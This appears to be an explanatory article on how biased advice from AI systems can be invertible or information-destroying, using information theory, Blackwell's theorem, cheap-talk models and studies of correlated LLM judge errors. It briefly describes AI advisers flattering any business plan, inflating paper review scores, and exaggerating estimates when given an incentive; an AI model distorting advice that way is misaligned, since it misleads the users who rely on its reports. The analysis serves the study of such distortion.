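# Invertible bias and information-destroying distortion in AI advice

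## What separates an invertible distortion from one that destroys information?

A distortion in advice is *invertible* if a listener who knows the adviser's habits can correct for it and recover the truth. An estate agent may make a flat sound better than it is, for example, but a buyer who knows how much the agent exaggerates can sometimes work out what the flat is like. A distortion destroys information when the adviser would say the same thing whatever the facts were. If a chatbot would praise any business plan to please the person who wrote it, its praise can't help that person tell whether the plan is weak. Economists call this kind of distortion a *garbling*.

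Suppose someone asks whether a business plan will turn a profit and thinks the odds are even. Three advisers know the answer. The first always tells the truth, the second always says the opposite, and the third ignores what it knows and answers by tossing a coin. Over a hundred plans, the truthful adviser is right every time, the opposite adviser never, and the coin-tosser about fifty times. The coin-tosser is more accurate than the opposite adviser but less informative. Anyone who knows they are dealing with the opposite adviser can reverse each answer and be right every time, whereas the coin-tosser's answer leaves the odds at even.

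The *adviser* is the person or AI system that knows something, and the *user* is whoever hears the advice and acts on it. The *state* is the fact in question (here, profit or loss), and the *report* is what the adviser says about it. The adviser's *reporting rule* gives the probability of each report in each state. The user's *prior belief* is the probability they gave each state before hearing the report.

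Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines the prior belief with the reporting rule. For a state *s* and a report *r*,

*p*(*s* | *r*) = *p*(*r* | *s*) · *p*(*s*) / Σ *p*(*r* | *s′*) · *p*(*s′*),

where the sum runs over every state *s′*. In words: take the prior probability of the state, multiply it by the chance that this state would produce this report, and divide by the total of the same product over all the states. When the opposite adviser says "yes", the chance of hearing that about a profitable plan is 0, so the belief in a profit falls from one half to 0. When the coin-tosser says "yes", the chance of hearing it is one half either way, and the belief stays where it was.

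Most real cases fall between these. Suppose 30% of plans are profitable, and an adviser approves all of those but also 60% of the unprofitable ones. A "yes" then raises the user's belief that a plan is profitable from 30% to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.42), or about 42%. After a "no", the user can be certain the plan is unprofitable, because the adviser never rejects a profitable one.

### One-to-one, many-to-one and random rules

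The distinction comes from communication engineering. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948), the founding paper of information theory, distinguishes distortion from noise. Under distortion, a given signal always arrives altered in the same way. If no two different signals arrive looking the same, the receiver can correct the distortion, "at least in principle", by reversing the alteration. Under noise, chance also affects what arrives, and the receiver generally cannot reconstruct the original with certainty by any operation on the received signal.

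For advice the definitions run as follows. A reporting rule is invertible if it is one-to-one, giving every state its own report. It then *separates* the states. A rule destroys information if it is many-to-one, so that it *pools* several states under one report, or if it is random in such a way that the same report can come from different states. (Randomness in the wording alone does no damage. An adviser who calls every excellent plan "great" or "superb" on the toss of a coin, and never uses those words for any other plan, has lost nothing.)

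An adviser who scores plans from 1 to 10 and always adds two points has an invertible rule if scores can go above 10, because the user can subtract two. If scores stop at 10, plans worth 8, 9 and 10 all get a 10, so the user cannot tell them apart but can still recover the true scores of plans worth 1 to 7. One adviser can therefore distort in both ways at once, so in practice it is useful to ask where on the scale a distortion is invertible.

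### How much a report tells

Shannon also supplied the measure. The uncertainty, or entropy, of a state is *H*(*S*) = −Σ *p*(*s*) log₂ *p*(*s*), in bits. An even-odds yes/no question has an entropy of one bit and a settled question has none. *Mutual information* is the average amount by which the report reduces that uncertainty:

*I*(*S*; *R*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *R*).

The last term is the average uncertainty left after the report. The truthful adviser leaves none, so the information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The opposite adviser also provides 1 − 0 = 1 bit, because a user who knows the rule is just as certain after hearing a falsehood as after hearing the truth. The coin-tosser leaves the full 1 bit of uncertainty, so the information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

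Counting correct answers mismeasures the information an adviser provides. Shannon gave the example of a line that sends 1,000 binary digits a second, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and gets one in a hundred wrong. The line conveys 919 bits a second rather than 990, because the recipient does not know *which* digits are wrong. Someone who receives a 0 can be only 99% sure that the sender sent a 0, which leaves 0.081 bits of uncertainty per digit. Counting correct digits would also credit a line of pure noise with 500 bits a second, because it agrees with the sender half the time, though a coin flipped at the receiving end would do as well. Shannon's measure is symmetrical, so an adviser that is wrong 99 times in 100 provides the same 0.919 bits per answer as one that is right 99 times in 100.

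The number depends on the prior. If the user was already 90% sure of a profit, even a perfect adviser can provide only 0.47 bits. The number is also an average, so a single honest report can leave a user less certain than before. Suppose a plan makes a profit if at least one of two customers signs, and each independently signs with probability one half. The user starts out 75% confident of a profit. If an adviser truthfully reports that the first customer declined, the user's confidence drops to 50%, the greatest possible uncertainty for a yes/no question. If the adviser truthfully reports that the first customer signed, the user becomes certain of a profit. Averaged over both cases, the report provides 0.31 bits.

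### What later processing cannot restore

A user with a poor report may try to squeeze more out of it, by discounting it, rephrasing it or handing it to a second AI model for analysis. The *data-processing inequality* sets the limit. In Yao Xie's lecture notes for a Duke University course on information theory it reads: "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference". In symbols, if someone produces *Z* from the report *R* alone, with no other access to the state *S*, then

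*I*(*S*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*S*; *R*).

The two sides are equal when the processing discards no information about the state. For example, subtracting two points from an inflated score discards nothing. It also adds nothing, because the inflated score already contained all the information, but it puts the score in a form that a person can use directly. Working back from the report to the state in this way is called *decoding*, or discounting. Even the best decoding of the coin-tosser's answers yields zero bits, because those answers contain no information about the state.

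The inequality limits only what can be recovered from the advice alone. A second adviser who has read the plan itself brings new evidence, which the inequality does not limit. Shannon showed that to repair a long run of garbled messages, an observer who sees both the original and the garbled version must supply as many bits as the uncertainty that the garbled version left. For the coin-tosser, that uncertainty is one bit per question, so the observer must supply the whole answer.

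Asking the same adviser again helps with noise but not with pooling. If an adviser is right 75% of the time and makes independent errors on each attempt, the majority verdict over three attempts is right 84% of the time, and more attempts improve it further. Repeating the question doesn't help with an adviser that gives every plan a 10, because the score will be the same each time.

### False, biased and uninformative

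Everyday complaints about advice tend to confuse falsity, bias and informativeness. A report is *false* if, taken at face value, it doesn't match the state. The *bias* of reports is the average gap between them and the state. Their *informativeness* is the mutual information between them and the state.

How often a source is right does not measure how much information it carries. Someone who knows nothing can get about half the questions on a true-or-false test right by guessing, as the LessWrong entry *Reversed stupidity is not intelligence* points out. The entry also gives the example of a stopped clock, which is right twice a day but gives no information about the time. A clock that runs exactly five minutes fast is never right, but anyone who knows about the error can subtract five minutes to get the correct time.

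UNECE's *UN Regulation No 39* (2025), a United Nations standard for approving vehicles, allows speedometers to be biased in one direction. A speedometer may not show less than the true speed, but it may show more, by up to 10% plus 4 km/h at the test speeds. At a true 120 km/h, the display may read anything from 120 to 136 km/h.

The three properties vary independently, as the ten-point scale shows. Let all ten scores be equally likely, so that a full answer is worth log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits:

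| Reporting rule | Exactly right | Average bias | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the true score | always | 0 | 3.32 |
| Adds 2, with no ceiling | never | +2 | 3.32 |
| Adds 2, with a ceiling at 10 | 1 in 10 | +1.7 | 2.85 |
| Turns the scale upside down (1 becomes 10, 2 becomes 9) | never | 0 | 3.32 |
| Gives every plan a 10 | 1 in 10 | +4.5 | 0 |
| Picks a score at random | 1 in 10 | 0 | 0 |

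The upside-down adviser works like the opposite adviser, but on a longer scale. It overrates bad plans and underrates good ones, and these errors cancel out, so checking average bias would reveal no problem with either its scores or the random ones.

Advisers that are always wrong are rare in practice, because an adviser would have to know the right answer to avoid it every time. The LessWrong entry similarly notes that faulty reasoning does not produce "antitrue" conclusions that one could simply negate. A poor adviser's answers are therefore likely to be closer to random than to consistently reversed.

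### Four toy reporters

Never saying anything false is no guarantee either. Zack Davis, in *Algorithms of Deception!* (2019), wrote four reporters as short Python programs. Each observes a long series of numbers, in which 1 comes up half the time, 2 a quarter of the time, 3 three times in sixteen and 4 once in sixteen. Each passes reports to another program, Audience, which takes them at face value and estimates how common every number is. In the story that goes with the code, Audience buys a supply in proportion to the expected share of 4s, and the reporter happens to be the seller. With 100,000 numbers, Audience arrived at these estimates:

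| Reporter's rule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports every number | 50.0% | 25.0% | 18.7% | 6.2% |
| Reports "4" every time | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Reports every 4, but only a fifth of the other numbers | 39.7% | 20.3% | 14.9% | 25.2% |
| Reports "1 or 4" whenever either comes up | 28.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 28.1% |

The selective reporter and the merging reporter never issue a false report, yet both leave Audience expecting at least four times too many 4s. One reader commented under the post that the two did not seem like different algorithms, since each gives only part of the evidence. For a *literal user*, who takes reports at face value as Audience does, the difference indeed matters little.

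They differ a great deal for an *informed user*, who knows the reporting rule and corrects for it accurately. Knowing that the selective reporter drops four in five of the 1s, 2s and 3s, this user can multiply the reported counts of those numbers by five and recalculate the shares. That gives 49.7%, 25.4%, 18.6% and 6.3%, all within half a percentage point of the truth. The user can't recover the dropped numbers themselves, so the rule is invertible if the state is the long-run frequencies but destroys information if the state is the series itself. Whether a distortion is invertible therefore depends on which state is at issue.

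This arithmetic doesn't work on the merging reporter. An informed user can tell that 1s and 4s together make up 56% of the series, but not how that 56% divides between them. The loss looks modest in bits, with information falling from 1.70 bits per number to 1.42, but the distinction between 1s and 4s is the only one that Audience's purchases depend on. Mutual information counts all distinctions alike, so it doesn't measure how much a loss harms a particular user.

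### What the user has to know

A user can invert a distortion only if the reporting rule allows it and they know enough about that rule. A driver who sees 136 km/h on the dashboard and knows only the UN regulation can conclude that the true speed is between 120 and 136 km/h, if the permitted band also holds between the test speeds. A driver who knows that this particular car reads 5% high can calculate that the true speed is about 129.5 km/h.

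An invertible report can give no information to a user who doesn't know the adviser's rule. For example, a user might think they are equally likely to face the truthful adviser or the opposite adviser. Either adviser's answer carries a full bit for a user who knows the rule. But for this user, the first "yes" is as likely to be a lie about a bad plan as the truth about a good one, so their belief that the plan is good stays at one half. A user who is 90% sure of facing the truthful adviser gets 0.53 bits from the first answer. A user who is wrongly certain of facing the opposite adviser will reverse every true answer and be wrong each time.

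The same condition applies to machines that read reports. In *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), language models given an incentive to favor a higher estimate typically reported the true number plus a constant. A decoder that read the number could subtract the constant, but one that used only embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning, recovered almost no information from the same messages.

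## What does each kind of distortion cost the user?

The cost of a distortion depends partly on who hears it. Suppose a user has to estimate the quality of a business plan, and the true quality is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. Four advisers know the true number, and each distorts it in a different way:

- A adds 2 to every score.
- B adds 2 but never goes above 10, whether because the scale stops there or because of its own motives.
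- C gives every plan a 9.
- D adds a whole number picked at random from −2 to 2.

A common measure of the harm to the user is *mean squared error*, the average of the squared gap between the user's estimate and the true quality. Because the gap is squared, one error of 4 points counts as much as sixteen errors of 1 point. A literal user takes the score as the estimate. An informed user's best estimate is the average of the true qualities that could have produced that score, weighted by their probabilities given the score.

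| Adviser | Error, literal user | Error, informed user | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: adds 2 | 4 | 0 | 3.32 |
| B: adds 2, stops at 10 | 3.3 | 0.2 | 2.85 |
| C: always says 9 | 20.5 | 8.25 | 0 |
| D: adds −2 to 2 at random | 2 | 1.5 | 1.34 |

With A, a literal user's estimate is always 2 points too high, so the squared error is 2² = 4. An informed user subtracts the 2 and makes no error.

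With B, a literal user overrates plans worth 1 to 8 by 2 points and a plan worth 9 by 1 point, and is right about a plan worth 10. The average squared error is (8 × 4 + 1 + 0) / 10 = 3.3. An informed user is unsure only about a score of 10, which could mean the plan is worth 8, 9 or 10. The best guess is 9, which is one point off for two plans in ten, so the average squared error is 0.2.

A literal user of C has squared errors ranging from 64 for a plan worth 1 to 0 for a plan worth 9, with an average of 20.5. An informed user ignores C and guesses 5.5, the middle of the range, for an average squared error of 8.25. A user with no adviser would do as well as the informed user, so a literal user would be better off without C.

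A user who takes D's scores at face value has an average squared error of (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) / 5 = 2. An informed user can improve on this only near the ends of the scale. A score of 12 must come from a plan worth 10, and an 11 from a plan worth 9 or 10. In the middle, the score is already the best guess. For example, a 6 could come from a plan worth anything from 4 to 8, and the best guess is still 6. Over the 50 equally likely combinations of quality and random addition, the informed user's squared errors total 75, an average of 1.5. D leaves 1.98 of the original 3.32 bits of uncertainty, so its scores carry 1.34 bits.

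A is therefore worse than D for literal users and better than D for informed ones.

### Bias and variance

A literal user's mean squared error has two parts:

mean squared error = (average error)² + variance of the error,

where the variance measures how widely the errors scatter around their own average. A's 4 is all bias (2² + 0) and D's 2 is all variance (0 + 2). C has plenty of both, 3.5² + 8.25. Subtracting a constant from every score can remove the bias but leaves the variance alone. For B, whose error is 1.7² + 0.41, subtracting the average bias of 1.7 would leave 0.41. An informed user gets down to 0.2 by subtracting 2 from most scores but only 1 from a 10.

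The same split appears in real AI scores. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (Qin, Jie and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepSeek-V3.2's ratings of 7,083 machine-learning papers, on a scale from 1 to 10, with the average ratings from human reviewers. With a plain review form, the model rated papers 1.46 points too high on average. A second prompt asked it to be as selective as a senior conference reviewer and to give the lower rating when in doubt. This cut the average inflation to 0.20 points, but the standard deviation of the errors barely changed, from 1.157 to 1.153. Mean squared error therefore fell from about 3.5 to 1.4, almost entirely because the bias shrank. The rank correlation between the model's ratings and the human ratings rose only from 0.377 to 0.387, so the new prompt had roughly the same effect as subtracting a constant from every rating. Some of the remaining scatter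 comes from the human reviewers, who often disagree with each other.

Some models come closer to C. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) gave two open-weight models three groups of papers, which human reviewers had scored 3.4, 5.4 and 6.8 on average. Working from the text alone, both models gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2. Subtracting a constant would lower these averages but would not separate the weak group from the strong one.

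### Which adviser is more dishonest?

Suppose a share *s* of users is literal and the rest are informed. The average cost of A is 4*s*, because informed users lose nothing. The average cost of D is 2*s* + 1.5(1 − *s*). The two are equal when *s* is 3/7, so A is the less harmful adviser if fewer than about 43% of users are literal. B's cost is 3.3*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*), and adding it to the comparison gives four different orderings:

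| Share of literal users | From least to most harmful |
|---|---|
| Below 2/9 | A, B, D, C |
| 2/9 to 3/7 | B, A, D, C |
| 3/7 to 1/2 | B, D, A, C |
| Above 1/2 | D, B, A, C |

C comes last for everyone, but the order of the other three depends on the audience. Anyone who makes a single ranking of advisers by how harmful their dishonesty is must therefore make an assumption, stated or not, about who is listening. Auditors who compare scores with the truth assume that every user is literal, while those who count bits assume that every user is informed.

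The ranking also depends on what the user is deciding. If the user is choosing between two plans of different quality, both scored by the same adviser, even a literal user can rely on A, because the better plan still gets the higher score. If the user tosses a coin to settle ties, B leads to the worse plan one time in thirty, D one time in nine and C half the time. A's exaggeration misleads a literal user only when the absolute level matters, as when a plan worth 5 has to meet a minimum of 6.

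### What Blackwell's theorem guarantees

Mean squared error is only one way to price mistakes, and an informed user might care about something else. A theorem by the statistician David Blackwell covers every decision at once. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, counts source *X* as more informative than source *Y* if, in every decision problem, a user of *X* can achieve any result that a user of *Y* can. (On this definition, two sources can each be "more informative" than the other, which makes them equivalent.) *Y* is a garbling of *X* if someone who sees only *X*'s reports could imitate *Y*'s:

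*p*(*y* | *s*) = Σ *g*(*y* | *x*) · *p*(*x* | *s*),

where the sum runs over *X*'s reports. The rule *g* turns each report *x* into a report *y*, possibly with the help of chance, and does not depend on the state *s*. The theorem states that *X* is at least as good as *Y* in every decision exactly when *Y* is a garbling of *X*.

If *Y* is a garbling of *X*, a user of *X* can imitate *Y*'s report and act as a user of *Y* would, so they can do at least as well. It is harder to prove the converse, that a source which is at least as good in every decision can always imitate its rival. Blackwell proved this for two states in 1951 and left the general case open. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof of the equivalence that also covers sources with infinitely many possible reports.

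An invertible distortion doesn't hurt informed users in any decision, because they can recover the true scores from A's. A garbling never helps them, and if they can't undo it, it hurts them in at least one decision, though not necessarily in all. For example, B's ceiling makes no difference to an informed user who only wants to know whether a plan is worth at least 6.

The theorem cannot rank many pairs of sources, including B and D, because neither source in the pair is a garbling of the other. B's scores carry more than twice as many bits as D's and give informed users a smaller mean squared error. But D is the better adviser for a bet that wins £1 if a plan is worth exactly 10 and loses £1 otherwise. When B gives a 10, the chance that the plan is worth 10 is one in three, so B's user never bets. D gives a 12 to one plan in fifty, and each of those plans is certain to be worth 10, so D's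 user can bet on them and win.

### Users who decode wrongly

The theorem assumes a user who knows the reporting rule, revises beliefs by Bayes' rule and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) points out that anyone who does worse with a more informative source cannot be such a user. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) considers other ways of updating and proves that ranking sources by garbling matches ranking them by their value to the user only if the user's updating is "essentially" Bayesian. The guarantee doesn't cover literal users, who do twice as badly with A as with D even though D is a garbling of A.

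Braghieri (2023), in *Biased Decoding and the Foundations of Communication*, works out the value of information for such users. In the model, users act on their own beliefs, which may be wrong, while the true probabilities determine how well they do. The loss compared with knowing the state then splits into two parts. One is the loss that even a perfect decoder would suffer, and the other comes from misreading the report. For the literal users of the four advisers, the split is:

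| Adviser | Loss even with perfect decoding | Extra loss from taking scores literally |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 |
| B | 0.2 | 3.1 |
| C | 8.25 | 12.25 |
| D | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Teaching users how the adviser distorts its advice can remove only the losses in the right-hand column. It would remove all of the loss from A and nearly all of it from B, but little of it from D, where removing the rest requires changing the adviser.

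Advice can also have negative value, as C's does for literal users. In Braghieri's example, a British driver arrives at a German car park with two gates, marked *Einfahrt* (entrance) and *Ausfahrt* (exit). The entrance is on the right in 80% of car parks, but the driver expects it on the left, so without signs they would choose correctly 20% of the time. If they can read German, the signs raise this to 100%. If they think *Ausfahrt* means entrance, the signs lower it to zero, even though the signs are perfectly informative.

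Reading too much into a report is more dangerous than reading too little. Suppose a plan has an even chance of making a profit and an adviser is right 70% of the time, so that a "yes" should raise the user's confidence to 70%. A user who jumps to 90% will pay 80p for a ticket that returns £1 if the plan makes a profit, and so lose an average of 10p on a ticket they would not have bought without the adviser. A user who moves only to 60% will miss a good opportunity by turning down the ticket at 65p, but they would have turned it down without the adviser too. Braghieri proves the general version for two states and two reports. Users who get the direction right and never move further than the evidence warrants are at least as well off with the advice as without it, whatever they are deciding. For users who move too far, there is always some decision in which the advice does harm.

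Braghieri also shows that, in this two-state setting, a perfectly revealing source is the best possible source for any user who knows which report points to which state, even if they misjudge how strong the evidence is. It is the worst possible source for a user who has the two reports the wrong way round. The first result does not extend to ten states. A's scores reveal the quality perfectly, and literal users rightly take a higher score to mean a better plan, but these users would still be better off with D.

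### Averaging over many advisers

The case for D becomes much stronger when users can consult several advisers instead of one. If a user averages the scores of *n* advisers like D, and each adds its random number independently, the errors tend to cancel and the mean squared error falls to 2/*n*. The error is 0.2 with ten advisers and 0.1 with twenty. This works for literal users too, because they don't need to know how the advisers distort their scores. A literal user who averages the scores of a hundred advisers like A still ends up 2 points too high.

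If every user averages the advice of twenty advisers like D, each user loses about 0.1. The average loss from A is higher than that once one user in forty takes its advice literally. So when independent opinions are easy to get, honest but noisy advice is safer than precise but exaggerated advice.

Everything hangs on the word "independent". If the errors of any two advisers have a correlation of *ρ*, the error of the average is 2/*n*ₑ instead of 2/*n*, where

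*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

is the *effective number* of advisers. At a correlation of 0 it equals *n*. At a correlation of 1 it stays at one, because every adviser makes the same error. In between, it can never exceed 1/*ρ* however many advisers the user adds.

### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that language models' errors are far from independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better and compared their verdicts with trusted labels. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right about 92% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Ten smaller open-weight judges were less accurate and also less correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from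 seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer.

If advisers like D had errors as correlated as those of these models, averaging would help much less:

| Panel | Correlation | Effective number | Error if independent | Error with this correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three frontier models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 | 0.67 | 1.42 |
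| Ten open-weight judges (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Nine models (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 0.22 | 0.92 |

These correlations are for right-or-wrong verdicts, so the last two columns are only a rough guide for scores. Kohli's accuracy figures fit the same pattern, though. The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. If the models' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time.

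Kohli grouped the questions by how much people disagreed about them and found that difficulty, measured this way, explained only 7% of the shortfall, so hard questions seem to be a small part of why models fail together. Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a legal question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly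 on 98.4%.

Reported correlations are higher still for numerical advice, but harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues compared 20 models' ratings of job applicants with human ratings and found error correlations of about 0.65 between typical models from different companies. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. In both studies each model's error is its answer minus a common benchmark, so noise in the benchmark enters every model's error. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing a mistaken belief about any question. The 0.77 figure therefore probably overstates how far the three models share mistakes.

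Spiro's results also contain a shared bias like A's. All three models overestimated the chance that the answer would be "yes", by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points, so averaging them would leave an overestimate of 11 points. But in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), most models scored papers higher than human reviewers did, while GPT-5.4 scored them lower. On papers from one 2025 conference, Llama-3.3-70B's scores were 1.81 points too high and GPT-5.4's were 0.54 too low. Averaging those two would partly cancel their biases, leaving scores about 0.6 points too high, but a user would have to know which models score too high and which too low to rely on this.

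A second opinion from another model can still be worth having. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.68 when one model answers the same question repeatedly and 0.47 across models from different families. On a set of competition mathematics problems, panels of different models beat repeated answers from one model by 12 to 17 percentage points. But models from different companies can still make similar errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a judge from Google's Gemma family and a large judge from Alibaba's Qwen family had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Hossain and colleagues got more independence by mixing levels of ability. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%,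 although a panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%.

AI advice therefore resembles A in some respects and D in others, and each part of the error needs its own remedy. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) divided each of 74.9 million word ratings from ten open-weight models into four parts: what the models agree on about a word, a constant offset for each model, a model's particular quirk about that word, and random variation between repeated answers. A user who knows the constant offset can subtract it. Asking the same model again averages out the random variation, but averaging out the quirks, which made up 17% of the variance on average, requires asking other models. None of these steps corrects an error that all the models share, because it is part of what they agree on.

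Knowing how the models err can improve on a simple average. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, collected probability forecasts from 15 models and combined them with weights learned from 160 questions whose outcomes were known. On 94 later questions, the weighted forecasts were more accurate than any single model and than the mean or median of all 15. Kohli found much smaller gains on the sentence task, where the weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting, even with access to the correct answers.

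## When does a biased adviser exaggerate predictably, and when does it turn vague?

The advisers considered so far distort by habit, regardless of how the user responds. An adviser with a stake in the user's decision may choose its distortion, and may change it once the user starts correcting for it. Economists have studied this case since *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) modelled an informed adviser whose interests partly conflict with the user's.

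In the simplest version of the model, the state *s* is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. It might be the share of their savings that the user should put into a business plan. The adviser knows *s* and sends a message, and the user then picks a number. The user's loss is the squared gap between that number and *s*, while the adviser's is the squared gap between that number and *s* + *b*. The adviser therefore does best when the user's number is too high by *b*, which is the adviser's bias. Both of them know *b*. The messages are *cheap talk*, meaning that sending one doesn't itself add to the adviser's loss and the user can't check whether it's true.

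An *equilibrium* of the model is a reporting rule for the adviser and a response rule for the user such that neither side could do better by changing only its own rule.

### Why the exaggeration keeps growing

Suppose the bias is 0.12 and the adviser adds 0.12 to every state. When the true state is *s*, a user who takes the report literally picks *s* + 0.12, which is the adviser's preferred choice. Once the user learns to subtract 0.12, they pick *s*, and the adviser has a reason to exaggerate more. When the true state is 0.50, the adviser can report 0.74 instead of 0.62, and the user will subtract 0.12 and pick 0.62. If the user then learns to subtract 0.24, the adviser has a reason to add 0.36, and the escalation continues without end.

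For the same reason, no invertible rule can be an equilibrium here, however elaborate. A user who decodes the rule always picks *s*, so at a state of 0.50 the adviser can get what it wants by sending the message the rule prescribes for 0.62.

The argument assumes that the adviser can distort its report slightly. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT slides on cheap talk, gives an example with four possible states (0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4). If the bias is 3/16 and the state is 0, telling the truth leaves the user's choice 3/16 below the adviser's ideal. Reporting 1/4 puts it only 1/16 above, so the adviser lies. If the bias is below 1/8, half the distance between states, even the smallest lie would move the choice further from the adviser's ideal than the truth would, so the adviser does best by being honest. By the same reasoning, an adviser that scores plans in whole points, for users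 who act on whole points, has no motive to exaggerate if its bias is under half a point. On a finer scale, a smaller bias would be enough to prevent full disclosure.

### How vague the adviser becomes

Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium the adviser reveals only which of several ranges the state lies in. The lengths of these ranges follow from a short calculation. A user who knows only the range picks its midpoint. At the boundary between two neighbouring ranges, the adviser must be indifferent between the two messages, since otherwise it would send the wrong message for some states nearby. Its ideal number there, the boundary plus *b*, must therefore be equally far from both midpoints. If the lower range has length *L* and the upper one has length *L*′, this means

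*L*/2 + *b* = *L*′/2 − *b*, so *L*′ = *L* + 4*b*.

Each range is 4*b* longer than the one below it. If there are *N* ranges and the lowest has length *L*, their lengths add up to *NL* + 2*bN*(*N* − 1), which must equal 1. Therefore, *N* ranges can fit only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1.

With a bias of 0.12, that expression is 0.48 for two ranges and 1.44 for three, so two is the maximum. The lower range has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26 and the upper one 0.74. The adviser in effect says "below 0.26" or "above 0.26", and the user picks 0.13 or 0.63. The average squared error within a range is its length squared over 12, so the user's average loss is (0.26³ + 0.74³)/12, or about 0.035. The loss would be 0 with full disclosure and 0.083 without any advice.

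Hasani Balyani and colleagues worked out the ranges for several biases to serve as a benchmark for language models. The first four rows below use their ranges, and the losses follow from the lengths:

| Bias | Number of ranges | Lengths, from bottom to top | User's loss | User's loss if the adviser decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, rising in steps of 0.04 to 0.263 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
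| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.17, 0.33, 0.49 | 0.013 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.333, 0.653 | 0.026 | 0.0064 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26, 0.74 | 0.035 | 0.0144 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.0625 |

Even with a bias of 0.01, the adviser tells the user only which of seven ranges the figure falls in, and from 0.25 upwards it conveys nothing. The ranges are widest at the top of the scale, because an adviser with an upward bias is more believable when it reports a low figure.

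The last column shows what the user would lose by letting the adviser pick the number. The adviser would always go too high by *b*, but it would use everything it knows. Wouter Dessein proved in 2002 that, in this setting, the user does better by handing over the decision than by listening to the adviser whenever cheap talk conveys any information. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2008) takes this result as a starting point.

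The adviser loses from the vagueness too. Wolitzky's slides show that its average loss always equals the user's loss plus *b*². With a bias of 0.12, the adviser's loss is 0.035 + 0.014, or about 0.050, compared with 0.014 under full disclosure. The adviser would therefore bind itself to tell the truth if it could. Without a binding promise, it will want to exaggerate as soon as it sees the state, and the user knows this.

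The user picks 0.13 in 26% of cases and 0.63 in the other 74%, so their choices average 0.5, the same as the average state. The bias makes these choices less precise without raising them on average. The language isn't inflated in any meaningful sense either, since the wording has no direct effect on payoffs and the two messages could just as well be "red" and "blue".

The model always has other equilibria with fewer ranges, including one in which the user ignores everything the adviser says. Crawford and Sobel argued for the equilibrium with the most ranges, which both sides prefer. Their proof that equilibria of this form exist contained errors, but Kono and Kandori (2021) supplied a correct one in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*.

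### Literal users bring exaggeration back

Real advisers inflate their language, and users fall for it. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) explains both by changing two of Crawford and Sobel's assumptions: the scale has no upper limit, and either some users take reports literally or the adviser is penalized for lying.

Suppose a share *a* of users are literal and the rest know the adviser's rule. The adviser cares about the average response, as a stock analyst might care about the reaction of the whole market, and wants that average to be *s* + *b*. If the rule is invertible, informed users pick *s*, whatever the wording. Literal users pick the report *r*. The adviser gets its wish if

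(1 − *a*) · *s* + *a* · *r* = *s* + *b*, which gives *r* = *s* + *b*/*a*.

The adviser has no reason to depart from this rule. If it sends any report *r*′, informed users subtract *b*/*a* and literal users accept *r*′, so the average response is *r*′ − *b*/*a* + *b*. This equals *s* + *b*, the response the adviser wants, only when *r*′ is the report the rule prescribes. A bigger exaggeration would push the average too high. Kartik and colleagues derive the same formula by calculus and prove that no other smooth, invertible rule that rises with the state is an equilibrium.

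Constant exaggeration therefore persists, and informed users lose nothing. It misleads only literal users, and each of them makes a larger error when there are fewer of them. With a bias of 0.12, the adviser adds 0.24 if half the users are literal, 1.2 if one in ten is, and 12 if one in a hundred is. Each literal user's squared error is (*b*/*a*)², so the average over all users is *b*²/*a*, which rises from 0.029 to 0.144 to 1.44 across the three cases. If a campaign taught most literal users to decode the advice and the adviser then adjusted, total harm would rise.

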